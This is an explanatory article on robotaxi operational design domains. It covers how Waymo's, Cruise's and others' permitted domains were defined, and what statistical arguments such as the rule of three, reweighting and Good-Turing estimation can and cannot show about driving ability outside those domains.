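# Robotaxis in Limited Operating Domains: What Their Success Shows About General Driving Ability

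## What an operational design domain is and why it matters for judging robotaxis

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human in the vehicle who could take over the driving. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing to a California regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid robotaxi trips each week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project.

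Every robotaxi service works inside an operational design domain (ODD), the set of places, roads, speeds, hours and weather for which the maker designed the driving system. How much a good record inside an ODD shows about general driving ability depends on what the ODD leaves out and why.

### The domain and its dimensions

SAE International (2021), an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, gives the usual definition of an operational design domain in J3016, its vocabulary of driving automation. The domain is the set of operating conditions under which a given driving system, or one feature of it, is meant to function. These conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a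 feature for slow freeway traffic that needs fair weather, good lane markings and no construction.

A feature has one domain, however many variables define it, and the vehicle is inside that domain only when every variable is within its limits. A car on an approved street at an approved hour is outside its domain if the street is icy and the domain excludes ice. The geographic limit is often a geofence, a mapped boundary that the software keeps the vehicle from crossing.

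Engineers can use ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, to describe a domain in detail. It divides conditions into three groups. Scenery is everything that stays in place, including things that change state, such as traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the things that move, chiefly other road users.

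Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is a good example because the company had to describe its California domain to regulators in plain words. The table sorts that description into ISO's groups.

| Group | What belongs in it | Waymo's California domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types and surfaces, lanes, junctions, signs, temporary structures | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, inside a mapped area |
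| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles, light, connectivity | Day and night; all rain and fog; no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Roads with any speed limit; no stated restriction on traffic |

Waymo's written domain excludes only places outside its map and widespread snow or ice. Other companies have declared much tighter limits. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' list *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, in May 2025 Zoox had approval for Foster City at up to 40 miles an hour and one district of San Francisco at up to 45, in nothing worse than light rain and fog. WeRide had approval for daytime only.

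Even a broad domain is not evidence of broad skill. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), engineers at the automated-trucking company Torc Robotics, point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that a domain specification covers where a system may operate but not what it must demonstrably do there. They prefer to reason in "competencies", each of which combines a behavior with a set of conditions and a criterion of success. For example, changing lanes in rain at 105 kilometers an hour, with a target gap of two seconds, is a competency that a tester can check. On this view, general driving ability is a very long list of competencies, and a robotaxi's record is evidence about the ones its trips required.

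### Why level 4 means a limited domain

SAE's numbered levels describe how a human and a driving system divide the work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it and planning maneuvers. Choosing the destination is not part of this work. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. At level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a human has to be ready to take over on request. Robotaxis without a human driver are level 4. No human has to be ready to take over because the system also performs the fallback, which is the response to a breakdown or to reaching the limits of its domain.

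The system and the human have the same roles at level 5 as at level 4, but a level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human reasonably could. A level 4 system therefore has a limited domain by definition, and SAE International objects to calling a car "fully automated" if it only works in one city center.

The level number is also a poor gauge of skill. Driverless airport shuttles have qualified as level 4 for decades, because a fixed course behind physical barriers removes nearly everything that makes driving hard. A level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do rather than on any measurement.

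### Four boundaries that are easy to confuse

News reports about where robotaxis "can drive" may refer to any of four things: the domain the company designed them for, the area where regulators permit them, the area where riders can book them, or the conditions in which they are running at a given hour. Waymo's past year in California shows how widely these can differ.

The table shows the designed domain, but Waymo needs permission from two state agencies to operate in it. The DMV approved a larger area on November 21, 2025. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo had been confined to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, for the most part, the city of Los Angeles. The new area included the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The California Public Utilities Commission gave the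 second approval almost nine months later, in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Its decision concerned an updated passenger safety plan, so the delay is weak evidence about how well the cars drive.

Waymo opened a smaller area to riders than regulators had approved. The company said it would expand gradually and prepare San Diego first, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Coverage can then grow suddenly. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

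The boundary that applies at a given hour can be narrower still. Waymo reserves the right to change the "operating parameters" for some or all of its cars, for example for certain times of day, road features or weather. A fleet whose domain includes all rain can therefore still stay off the road in the worst storms. This last boundary is the hardest for outsiders to see, but it matters most for judging ability because it governs exposure, the amount of driving the cars actually did under each condition.

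The four are not always nested. Freeways are in Waymo's stated domain, yet in November 2026 the DMV ordered the company to stop driving on them in California. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reported that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Anyone who had read only the domain statement would have thought the system could drive on freeways.

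### Detecting the edge of the domain, and stopping

Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous vehicles, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands over to a human. Level 3 and level 4 features have to enforce their own limits in this way. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the disclosed domain.

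A geofence is relatively easy to enforce because the software can compare the car's position with a map and plan no route across the line. Weather, road surface and lane markings are harder because the car has to perceive them. For *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) collected ten images for each of 232 conditions that can affect an automated vehicle, including 55 kinds of road marking and 12 kinds of weather. They then tested whether general-purpose models that process both images and text could name the conditions without special training. Splitting the job among several "expert" prompts, with definitions and step-by-step reasoning, worked best, while some other prompting methods made the models miss more conditions. The team chose the images for clarity and most show daytime scenes, so the test was easier than recognizing conditions through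 a wet windshield at night.

Some lapses in conditions don't count as leaving the domain. SAE International gives the example of a level 3 highway feature that requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can continue by using a digital map, combining data from its sensors or following the car ahead, but if they stay faded for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

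The map in that example is a detailed prior map, a record of the road, often in three dimensions, that the operator prepares before the service starts. The car can use it where its sensors have a poor view. Engineers have therefore supplied part of the car's competence on a mapped street in advance, and the car would have to drive without that help on an unmapped one.

A level 4 car can't rely on a person to take over, so it must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It may mean stopping in the lane, pulling off the road, or returning to a depot. In one example, a driverless car in a geofenced city center has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights,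 parks on the shoulder and summons help. Waymo says its cars choose where to stop by weighing live conditions, such as an open curb and nearby road users, along with parking law, likely congestion and its 3D maps. The cars use the same procedure for ordinary drop-offs.

All of this depends on the system detecting the problem. If the software misclassifies ice as wet asphalt, the car has left its domain but nothing triggers the fallback.

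### The long tail

ISO acknowledges that, in practice, no definition of an operational design domain covers everything that may happen where a system will drive. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and that a car encounters each kind once every ten million miles on average. Most people would never see any particular kind, but a car would encounter some odd situation every 1,000 miles on average. If a well-chosen domain removed 90% of the kinds, a car would still encounter one every 10,000 miles, and a large fleet would encounter many every day.

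Restricting a robotaxi's domain therefore reduces the number of rare situations it meets but doesn't eliminate them. J3016 gives two examples. In one, a driverless car comes upon unannounced road construction within its domain. In the other, it stops for a large object in its lane that turns out to be an empty bag. In both cases, a remote human looks at the scene and advises the car.

### Two readings of the same success

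Suppose a robotaxi service has driven well inside its domain for years. The system may drive competently, and the boundary may exist because of caution, law and business. Or the boundary may exclude situations the system could not have handled, which would partly explain the good record.

SAE International says in J3016 that domain limits generally reflect what the technology can do, and adds in a footnote that they may also reflect revenue potential or a company's approach to risk. Under J3016, a system able to drive on every road in the United States could count as level 5 even if a geofence kept it inside the country, provided the reasons for the geofence were legal or commercial. A boundary on a map is therefore not evidence of what a system can or can't do unless we know why it is there.

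These boundaries exist for different reasons. Waymo's choice to start with San Diego and leave other permitted areas for later looks like a business decision. Its exclusion of snow and ice "at this time" looks like a limit of the technology, or at least of what Waymo has validated. The freeway order in California is a legal restriction, but events on the road prompted it.

The York guidance recommends further restrictions where a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions it has defined. A road may therefore be outside the domain only because nobody has yet gathered evidence that the system is safe there, so the developer does not know whether the system could cope.

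Waymo favors the generous reading. It told regulators that experience had shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments". Waymo was describing its own product while asking for wider permission, and in the same filing it committed to a validation process before driverless service in any new area. It adds in its safety plan that its staff study how people drive in a new place and update the software before the cars drive there. These practices don't refute the claim that the technology transfers, but they mean that a successful launch in a new city tests the system and the preparation together.

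The choice between the readings bears on a wider dispute in machine learning. Driving systems now learn much of their behavior from very large collections of driving data. Optimists expect enough of this data to produce a general skill that carries over to situations the data hardly contains. Skeptics expect performance to drop in rare events, because the data has few examples of them. Robotaxis are good evidence for the optimists if the boundary reflects caution and legal limits, but a skeptic could have predicted the same record if the boundary screened out the rare events. Rare events also happen on ordinary city streets at noon, so part of the answer lies in whether the cars drove on correctly, stopped, or needed a person's advice when something odd happened inside the geofence.

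## What a record inside one domain can prove about driving outside it

How much a safe record inside a domain can prove about other conditions depends partly on arithmetic, which is the same whether a neural network, hand-written rules or a person did the driving.

### The crash rate as a weighted sum

Any driver's overall crash rate is an average over conditions, and each condition counts in proportion to its exposure:

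*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Each *w* is one condition's share of all miles, so the shares add up to 1. Each *r* is the number of crashes per mile in that condition. The conditions can be as broad as "freeways" or as specific as "left turns across traffic, in rain, after dark".

A robotaxi's record lets us estimate *r* for the conditions inside its domain. The record contains no miles or crashes in any other condition, so *r* could be anything there.

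Suppose a domain covers 70% of the miles that humans drive, and the system crashes there at 20% of the human rate. Suppose also that humans crash equally often everywhere, and call their rate 1. If the system drove all human miles, its overall rate would be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3*x*, where *x* is its unknown rate outside the domain. This equals the human rate when *x* is 0.86 / 0.3, or about 2.9, so the system would be no safer than humans overall if it crashed about 2.9 times as often as they do outside the domain.

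That margin means the system would have to be about 14 times worse outside its domain than inside. A jump that large would be astonishing only if the operator had drawn the boundary for business reasons. If the operator drew it because the system can't cope with what lies beyond, there is no reason to expect the rate outside to stay below any particular multiple of the rate inside.

The break-even point also depends on human risk. If people crash twice as often outside the domain as inside, the system breaks even at 1.9 times the human crash rate outside. If they crash half as often outside, it breaks even at 4.7 times. When the excluded miles are icy, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

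### The rule of three

Even inside the domain, the estimate of *r* may be very imprecise because the worst events are rare. If a fleet drives *n* miles without such an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

If the true rate is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If the rate were above 3/*n*, the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one event.

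The best-known application to self-driving cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND. The report starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

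These minimums assume a perfect record. After one death, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the requirement grows to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are modestly better than people takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement would require 11 billion miles for deaths, 161 million for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

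They thought such distances impractical because a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets are now large enough to make such distances practical. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, in disclosures used by *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million by the end of the summer.

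But the figure depends on its assumptions. Kalra and Paddock used the national average because they were considering cars that drive everywhere, and they noted that a system with a narrower domain needs a different human benchmark. The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same, independent risk. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that this may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, whereas real fleets receive updates and move to new places.

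Philip Koopman, a veteran researcher in self-driving safety, argued more strongly in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that every software update and every change in the environment could invalidate the earlier miles. Taken literally, this would prevent a fleet with weekly updates from ever accumulating a record, which seems too strict because many updates leave most of the driving behavior unchanged. As one way to defend a constant rate, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, unchanging safety subsystem could keep the overall rate steady by catching most errors of the learned software around it.

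A new type of road is a harder case. Suppose a company opens freeways to its cars and they drive 10 million miles there without a death. The upper bound on their death rate is 3 per 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million, which is more than 27 times the national human rate. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 90% chance of driving those 10 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have a one in three chance.

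Adding the new miles to the old ones assumes that both kinds of road have the same death rate, which is what is in doubt. If the same fleet had already driven 300 million miles on city streets without a death, the combined record would give a reassuring upper bound of about 1 death per 100 million miles, but that bound would depend on the same assumption.

Less severe events are much more informative. Average drivers would have nearly eight reported injuries in 10 million miles, so a freeway record with none would be strong evidence that the cars injure people less often than average drivers. It would still be weak evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes at 65 miles an hour may happen for different reasons than crashes that cause minor injuries.

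### Reweighting, and where it breaks down

The overall crash rate is a weighted sum of the rates in each condition, so an analyst who knows those rates can forecast the rate in another city by changing the weights. For example, a fleet might drive 10 million miles, 95% of them dry and 5% in rain, and have 19 crashes on dry roads and 3 in rain. That is 2 crashes per million dry miles and 6 per million wet ones, for an average of 2.2. In a city where 20% of the miles are wet, the forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6, or 2.8 crashes per million miles. This gives each rain crash four times its original weight, because the share of wet miles is four times as large in the new city.

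The correction is worth making because moving cars between cities could change Waymo's average crash rate without any change in the software. Jang estimated the company's reported crashes at 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. But larger weights make the forecast more sensitive to individual crashes. In the rain example, one more wet-road crash would raise the forecast from 2.8 to 3.2.

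Now suppose the new city also has snow, and the fleet has never driven in it. The weight for snow is its share of miles in the new city divided by its share in the record. Its share in the record is zero, so the weight is infinite. This is dangerous in practice because a spreadsheet may still produce a number. The data contain no snow crashes to multiply, so snow drops out of the total, as if the cars never crashed in it.

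*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets testers draw cases from a different mix than the one the system will face, provided the ratio between the two mixes is known and stays below a fixed limit. One way to guarantee this is to draw a fixed fraction of the tests from the target mix, which for a robotaxi company means doing some driving in snow.

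Reweighting also requires categories that capture the conditions affecting crash risk. A single category for rain, for example, may cover wide, well-drained streets in one city and steep hills with tram tracks in another. Partly because of such differences, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that crashes per mile do not settle a comparison, which also depends on geography, operating conditions and domain.

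### Borrowing evidence from the old domain

When a company enters a new city, its hundreds of millions of earlier miles are useful evidence, but it is difficult to decide how much they should count.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work out a cautious answer for a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor first states how confident they are that summer conditions are no worse than winter ones. The paper's example uses 90%, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method then finds the least favorable prior beliefs consistent with that statement and calculates how much confidence remains that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 scenarios.

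With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failures raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer performance is at least as good as winter performance.

The example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Robotaxis often expand the other way, from dry streets to snow or from slow roads to fast ones. An assessor then has no good reason to believe that the new conditions are "no worse", and without that belief the method offers little basis for applying the old evidence to them.

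Insurers face the same problem when they have to set a price before a service opens. Jang built a statistical model from 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and a measure of how similar cities are in their roads, population and past fatal crashes. For Miami, treated as a city with no record, the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. For Denver it was 0.2 to 3.9. The central forecasts deserve little trust, since for all three new cities in the study they fall far below the lowest rate in the four observed ones. But the wide intervals show how uncertain the crash rate in a new city remains, even with data from four others.

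Jang also checked whether knowing which cities are similar improved predictions for a city left out of the data. With four cities, it made no reliable difference. Simulations suggested that a test would need about twelve cities to usually detect an advantage for the model's learned measure of similarity over a cruder one. For this purpose, the number of different places in the record matters more than the number of miles.

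A company can keep the stakes low while it learns whether its cars drive safely in new conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which starts with a small, limited deployment and uses each stretch of safe operation to justify a somewhat larger one. This is a sensible way to expand, but it works by gathering evidence in the new conditions rather than inferring it from the old ones.

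### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Besides conditions that can be named, such as snow or freeways, the unknowns include rare situations that nobody has thought to list. A driving record can be used to estimate how often these will occur, provided that the domain stays the same.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type never seen before by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

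Suppose engineers sort the odd situations their cars meet into types, and after a million trips, 50 types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new type is 50 / 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. At that rate, about 25 of the next 500,000 trips would bring a new type, though the true count could easily be 15 or 35. The rate should fall gradually as fewer types remain unseen.

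This works because, if the million trips were shuffled, each would be equally likely to come last. The last trip would be of a new type only if no other trip in the record shared its type, which is true of 50 of the million trips. If the next trip is made under the same conditions, its chance of being a new type is also about 50 in a million.

A car can meet a new type of situation without failing at it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a system's accuracy into two parts, one for well-observed situations and one for those with too few observations, and weights each part by how often those situations occur. In the example, a car that fails in half of its new situations would fail in one on every 40,000 trips, while a car that fails in 1% of them would do so once every 2 million trips. Both cars meet new situations equally often, and the difference in how well they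 handle them is close to what people mean by general driving ability. For this reason, Li and colleagues count only new observations that are also failures.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into types, such as whether they count a mattress on the road as a different type from a sofa. Using data from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues divided 14 activities into 78 distinguishable states based on body tilt and intensity of movement. Finer divisions made a larger share of situations look under-observed. A company that used broad categories could therefore report very little novelty even if its cars had learned nothing.

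A more serious limitation is that Good-Turing assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. The number of types seen exactly once on the dry streets of Phoenix helps estimate how often new types will appear there, but it gives no information about buried curbs, snowplows or cars sliding backward downhill, which had practically no chance of appearing in the sample. When the domain changes, the old estimate could be wrong by any factor.

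Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues. That property makes it possible to test for a while and then stop. They observe that if the underlying probability could change arbitrarily between one test and the next, the task would be hopeless, because past results would not constrain future ones. Opening a new road type can have this effect, since the chance of meeting something new may jump as soon as cars start driving on it.

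### Rare events and the heavy tail

Rarity is a problem for learning as well as for measurement. Most driving data contain almost no information about the events that matter most for safety, which Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, engineers at the University of Michigan, call the "curse of rarity."

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why neural networks have trouble learning from rare critical events. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate in which direction to adjust the network. Suppose that only one example in a million involves a critical event, and that the others, which show ordinary driving, contribute only noise that averages to zero. Under a simplifying assumption about that noise, the estimate has at least a million times the variance of one that uses the critical examples alone.

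Liu and Feng recommend training on the critical events as a remedy, but someone has to identify those events. A collection of crashes is not enough, because the system also needs near misses in which a good maneuver prevented a crash, and within a single crash only the last few seconds may be relevant.

"Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles" stated in 2022 that autonomous vehicles were significantly less safe than human drivers. Crash comparisons have since made that judgment out of date inside Waymo's domain. The rarity of dangerous events evidently did not stop engineers from building a good driver for those streets. It is still a reason to doubt that ordinary miles, however many, will teach a system about events that those miles rarely include.

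Koopman's heavy-tail argument is about what happens when engineers fix each problem as they find it. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise they contain. The table shows both over a billion miles of testing, with the Good-Turing estimate added.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
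|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Good-Turing estimate of new kinds still to come | Close to zero | About one per million miles |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, none are left | 1.01 million miles |

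Suppose two cars start with the same safety record, but one faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other faces 100,000. A billion miles of testing, with fixes for the failures it reveals, can make the first car nearly perfect but improves the second by 1%. Koopman called this limit a ceiling in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He wrote that if the tail of rare surprises is heavy enough, repeatedly testing a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe.

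The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish whether robotaxis face a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of the slides. A company could learn a good deal about this by checking whether its latest failures are mostly repeats or mostly new. Outsiders rarely have a complete enough list of incidents to do this.

Koopman is less tentative in his later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he argues that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, because ordinary things combine in unfamiliar ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. The training data surely contain people, poles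 and stop signs, but the right behavior depends on how they fit together. Koopman adds that retraining does not always fix a known fault, and he expects that catching enough edge cases is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

Koopman's definition of an edge case makes the essay's argument harder to test. He counts anything that training under-represents as an edge case, and says that any mistake not due to faulty equipment is one by definition. Every such mistake then confirms the theory, even one in a common situation that a better design would have handled. To learn whether the tail of rare situations is heavy, we need a way to identify novel situations that doesn't depend on whether the car failed.

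### Skills that many situations share

The usual reply to Koopman is that a driver doesn't have to learn each situation separately. Someone who has never seen a sofa on the freeway will still brake or steer around it, as they would for a mattress or a ladder. Each case requires the driver to notice a solid object in the lane, estimate its path and avoid hitting it. If a few dozen such skills cover most rare situations, a system can be reliable in situations that aren't in its data.

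In Koopman's table, this would mean that the 100,000 kinds of surprise come from far fewer underlying weaknesses. Fixing one weakness would remove thousands of kinds at once, including many that no test car has met. Pal and colleagues similarly distinguish the nominal number of states from the smaller, effective number that remains once a system treats equivalent states alike. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) regards the tail as a serious problem, but notes that a rare case is not necessarily a difficult one, even if it never came up during development.

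The reply is most convincing for physical hazards, where a general rule such as "do not hit it" is nearly always right. It is weaker for situations like the worker with the stop sign, where a car can avoid every object and still do the wrong thing because it has misread what people intend. If skills carry over to new places, flaws do too, so a system that misjudges the depth of water will misjudge it in every city where streets flood.

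A robotaxi can also cope with novelty simply by slowing down, stopping and asking a person for help. Human drivers do something similar when a scene looks wrong to them. Koopman regards a computer driver backed by remote human assistants as the industry's real answer to edge cases, and he doesn't object to this if companies do it safely. The arrangement can keep passengers safe, but part of the general driving ability then comes from the remote assistant.

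### Observations that would separate the two readings

A good record inside a domain is consistent with both readings of robotaxi success, so the useful evidence comes from times when the domain changes or something unfamiliar happens within it. Four kinds of observation should turn out differently depending on which reading is correct.

| Observation | If the ability is general | If the domain screens out what the system can't do |
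|---|---|---|
| Time needed for each new city | Falls quickly and stays low, even in cities unlike the earlier ones | Stays long, or falls only for cities that resemble earlier ones |
| Failures on first exposure to a new condition | About as frequent in the first months as later | Frequent at first, then fewer as engineers fix them |
| Domain withdrawals | Rare and brief, mostly for legal or business reasons | Recurrent, after cars meet situations that earlier driving lacked |
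| Human help per mile | Keeps falling, with little change when the domain grows | Jumps at each expansion, or stops falling |

Expansion to new cities is not a clean test of general driving ability, because launch dates depend on permits, depots and money as well as driving skill. A rich company can prepare ten cities at once even if no city has become easier to prepare. A better measure is how many miles of local driving and how many software changes the company needed in each city before it removed the human safety driver.

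A system's first miles in a new domain are the most direct test, but they produce few crashes. Jang calculated how a first million miles in Miami would change the central forecast of 0.68 crashes per million miles. With no crashes it would drop to 0.30, and with three it would rise to 2.13, so one or two unlucky collisions can make the same system look good or bad. Deaths are too rare to be useful at this scale. By the rule of three, a million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three per million miles. Minor events such as wrong-lane entries, blocked intersections and hard braking are more informative because they happen more often.

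A withdrawal may reflect caution more than inability, since a careful company will pull its cars off a road on weaker evidence than a reckless one will. What happens next helps to distinguish the two. If the cars return within days and the problem doesn't recur, the gap in ability was probably narrow. If the company returns the cars after a fix and then has to withdraw them again for a related reason, the shared-skills reply becomes somewhat weaker.

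Requests for human help are informative only as a rate per mile, and the most useful rate is the one in newly added conditions. Koopman warns that more vehicles driving more miles in more cities will meet more edge cases, but total requests would rise with mileage even if the cars were excellent. A company-wide average can keep falling while the rate in new conditions rises sharply, because millions of easy miles outweigh the difficult ones.

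## Where robotaxis were allowed to start, and how fast they reached new cities

Waymo began offering driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in Chandler, Arizona, and neighboring Phoenix suburbs. By mid-September 2026 it had public riders in fifteen metropolitan areas. Permits and company announcements from those six years show what operators excluded from their first domains. The dates in these documents also give a rough check on whether later cities took less time to add, as they should if the driving ability is general.

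### What the first domains left out

The Phoenix suburbs have wide, straight streets and little rain. The first operating domain Waymo opened to the public there covered about 50 square miles and included roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The cars could run day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Arizona's rules also made the state an easy place to start, since a company needed little more than a written certification to run cars without drivers.

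San Francisco is denser, hillier and foggier than the part of Arizona where Waymo started. In September 2021, the California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits, which let a company charge for its services, to Waymo and to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The permits set very different limits for the two companies. The table compares those limits with Waymo's start in Arizona and with its California domain in 2026, as Waymo described it before the November freeway order.

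| | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | Cruise, San Francisco, 2021–22 | Waymo, San Francisco area, 2021–22 | Waymo, California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | About 50 square miles | Parts of San Francisco | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Bay Area, Sacramento, most of Southern California |
| Speed | Roads up to 45 mph | Up to 30 mph | Roads up to 65 mph | Any speed limit |
| Road type | Suburban streets | Surface streets | No stated restriction | Freeways, highways, city and rural roads |
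| Hours | Any | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Any | Any |
| Weather | No heavy rain or dust storms | Light rain and light fog | Rain and light fog, but no heavy rain | All rain and fog; no widespread snow or ice |
| Human driver in the car | No | No | Yes | No |

The last row explains much of why Waymo looks far more capable than Cruise in the two middle columns. According to Engadget's *Waymo and Cruise get DMV approval to offer autonomous rides in California*, Waymo's permit required a human behind the wheel and Cruise's did not. A company that wanted to sell rides early could keep a wide domain and pay for a driver in every car, or remove the driver and give up daytime service, higher speeds and driving in bad weather. The limits on supervised and driverless services therefore can't be compared as measures of the same skill.

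In 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise charge the public for driverless rides in 30 cars. The permit ruled out driving in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow.

Operating only late at night can make a robotaxi's record look better, both because the car meets less traffic and fewer cyclists and pedestrians, and because fewer people are around to report its failures. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes a January 2023 letter from San Francisco's transportation authority about autonomous cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or hours. The authority thought it had heard about only a fraction of these stops, partly because most reports came from late-night hours, when few people are on the streets.

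Baidu, the Chinese internet company, began charging for driverless Apollo Go rides in Wuhan in August 2022, with five cars in a zone of about 13 square kilometers. The cars ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., driving in daytime traffic but avoiding darkness, the opposite of Cruise's choice. If one technical barrier had dictated the hours, the two companies would probably have chosen the same ones. By 2024, Apollo Go was running around the clock in Wuhan, over an area of more than 3,000 square kilometers.

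Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened in Las Vegas in September 2025 with free rides only between a few fixed stops on and near the Strip. Fixed stops let engineers study every pickup point in advance, which helped because pulling over among other cars and pedestrians is often the most awkward part of a taxi trip. The rides were free because Zoox's vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, needed a federal exemption, and the one it had at the time covered demonstrations but not paid service.

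### Who set each limit, and why

Two California agencies issue permits for robotaxis. The DMV regulates the vehicles and issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The CPUC regulates passenger service and issues separate permits for rides with and without a driver.

Waymo took about nine years to get from testing with a driver to charging for driverless rides. The DMV allowed it to test with a driver from 2014 and without one from October 2018. After the 2021 deployment permit, the CPUC authorized passenger service with a driver in the car in early 2022. Later that year, the CPUC admitted Waymo to a pilot program for driverless rides, in which it could not charge for rides in test vehicles. The CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in August 2023. The California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver,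 down from a peak of 58. Only six have received a permit to test without a driver, and three have received a permit to deploy without one.

The limits in a deployment permit come largely from the applicant. The DMV requires a company to identify its domain and describe common conditions in which its cars could not operate, so the permit records what the company was ready to certify.

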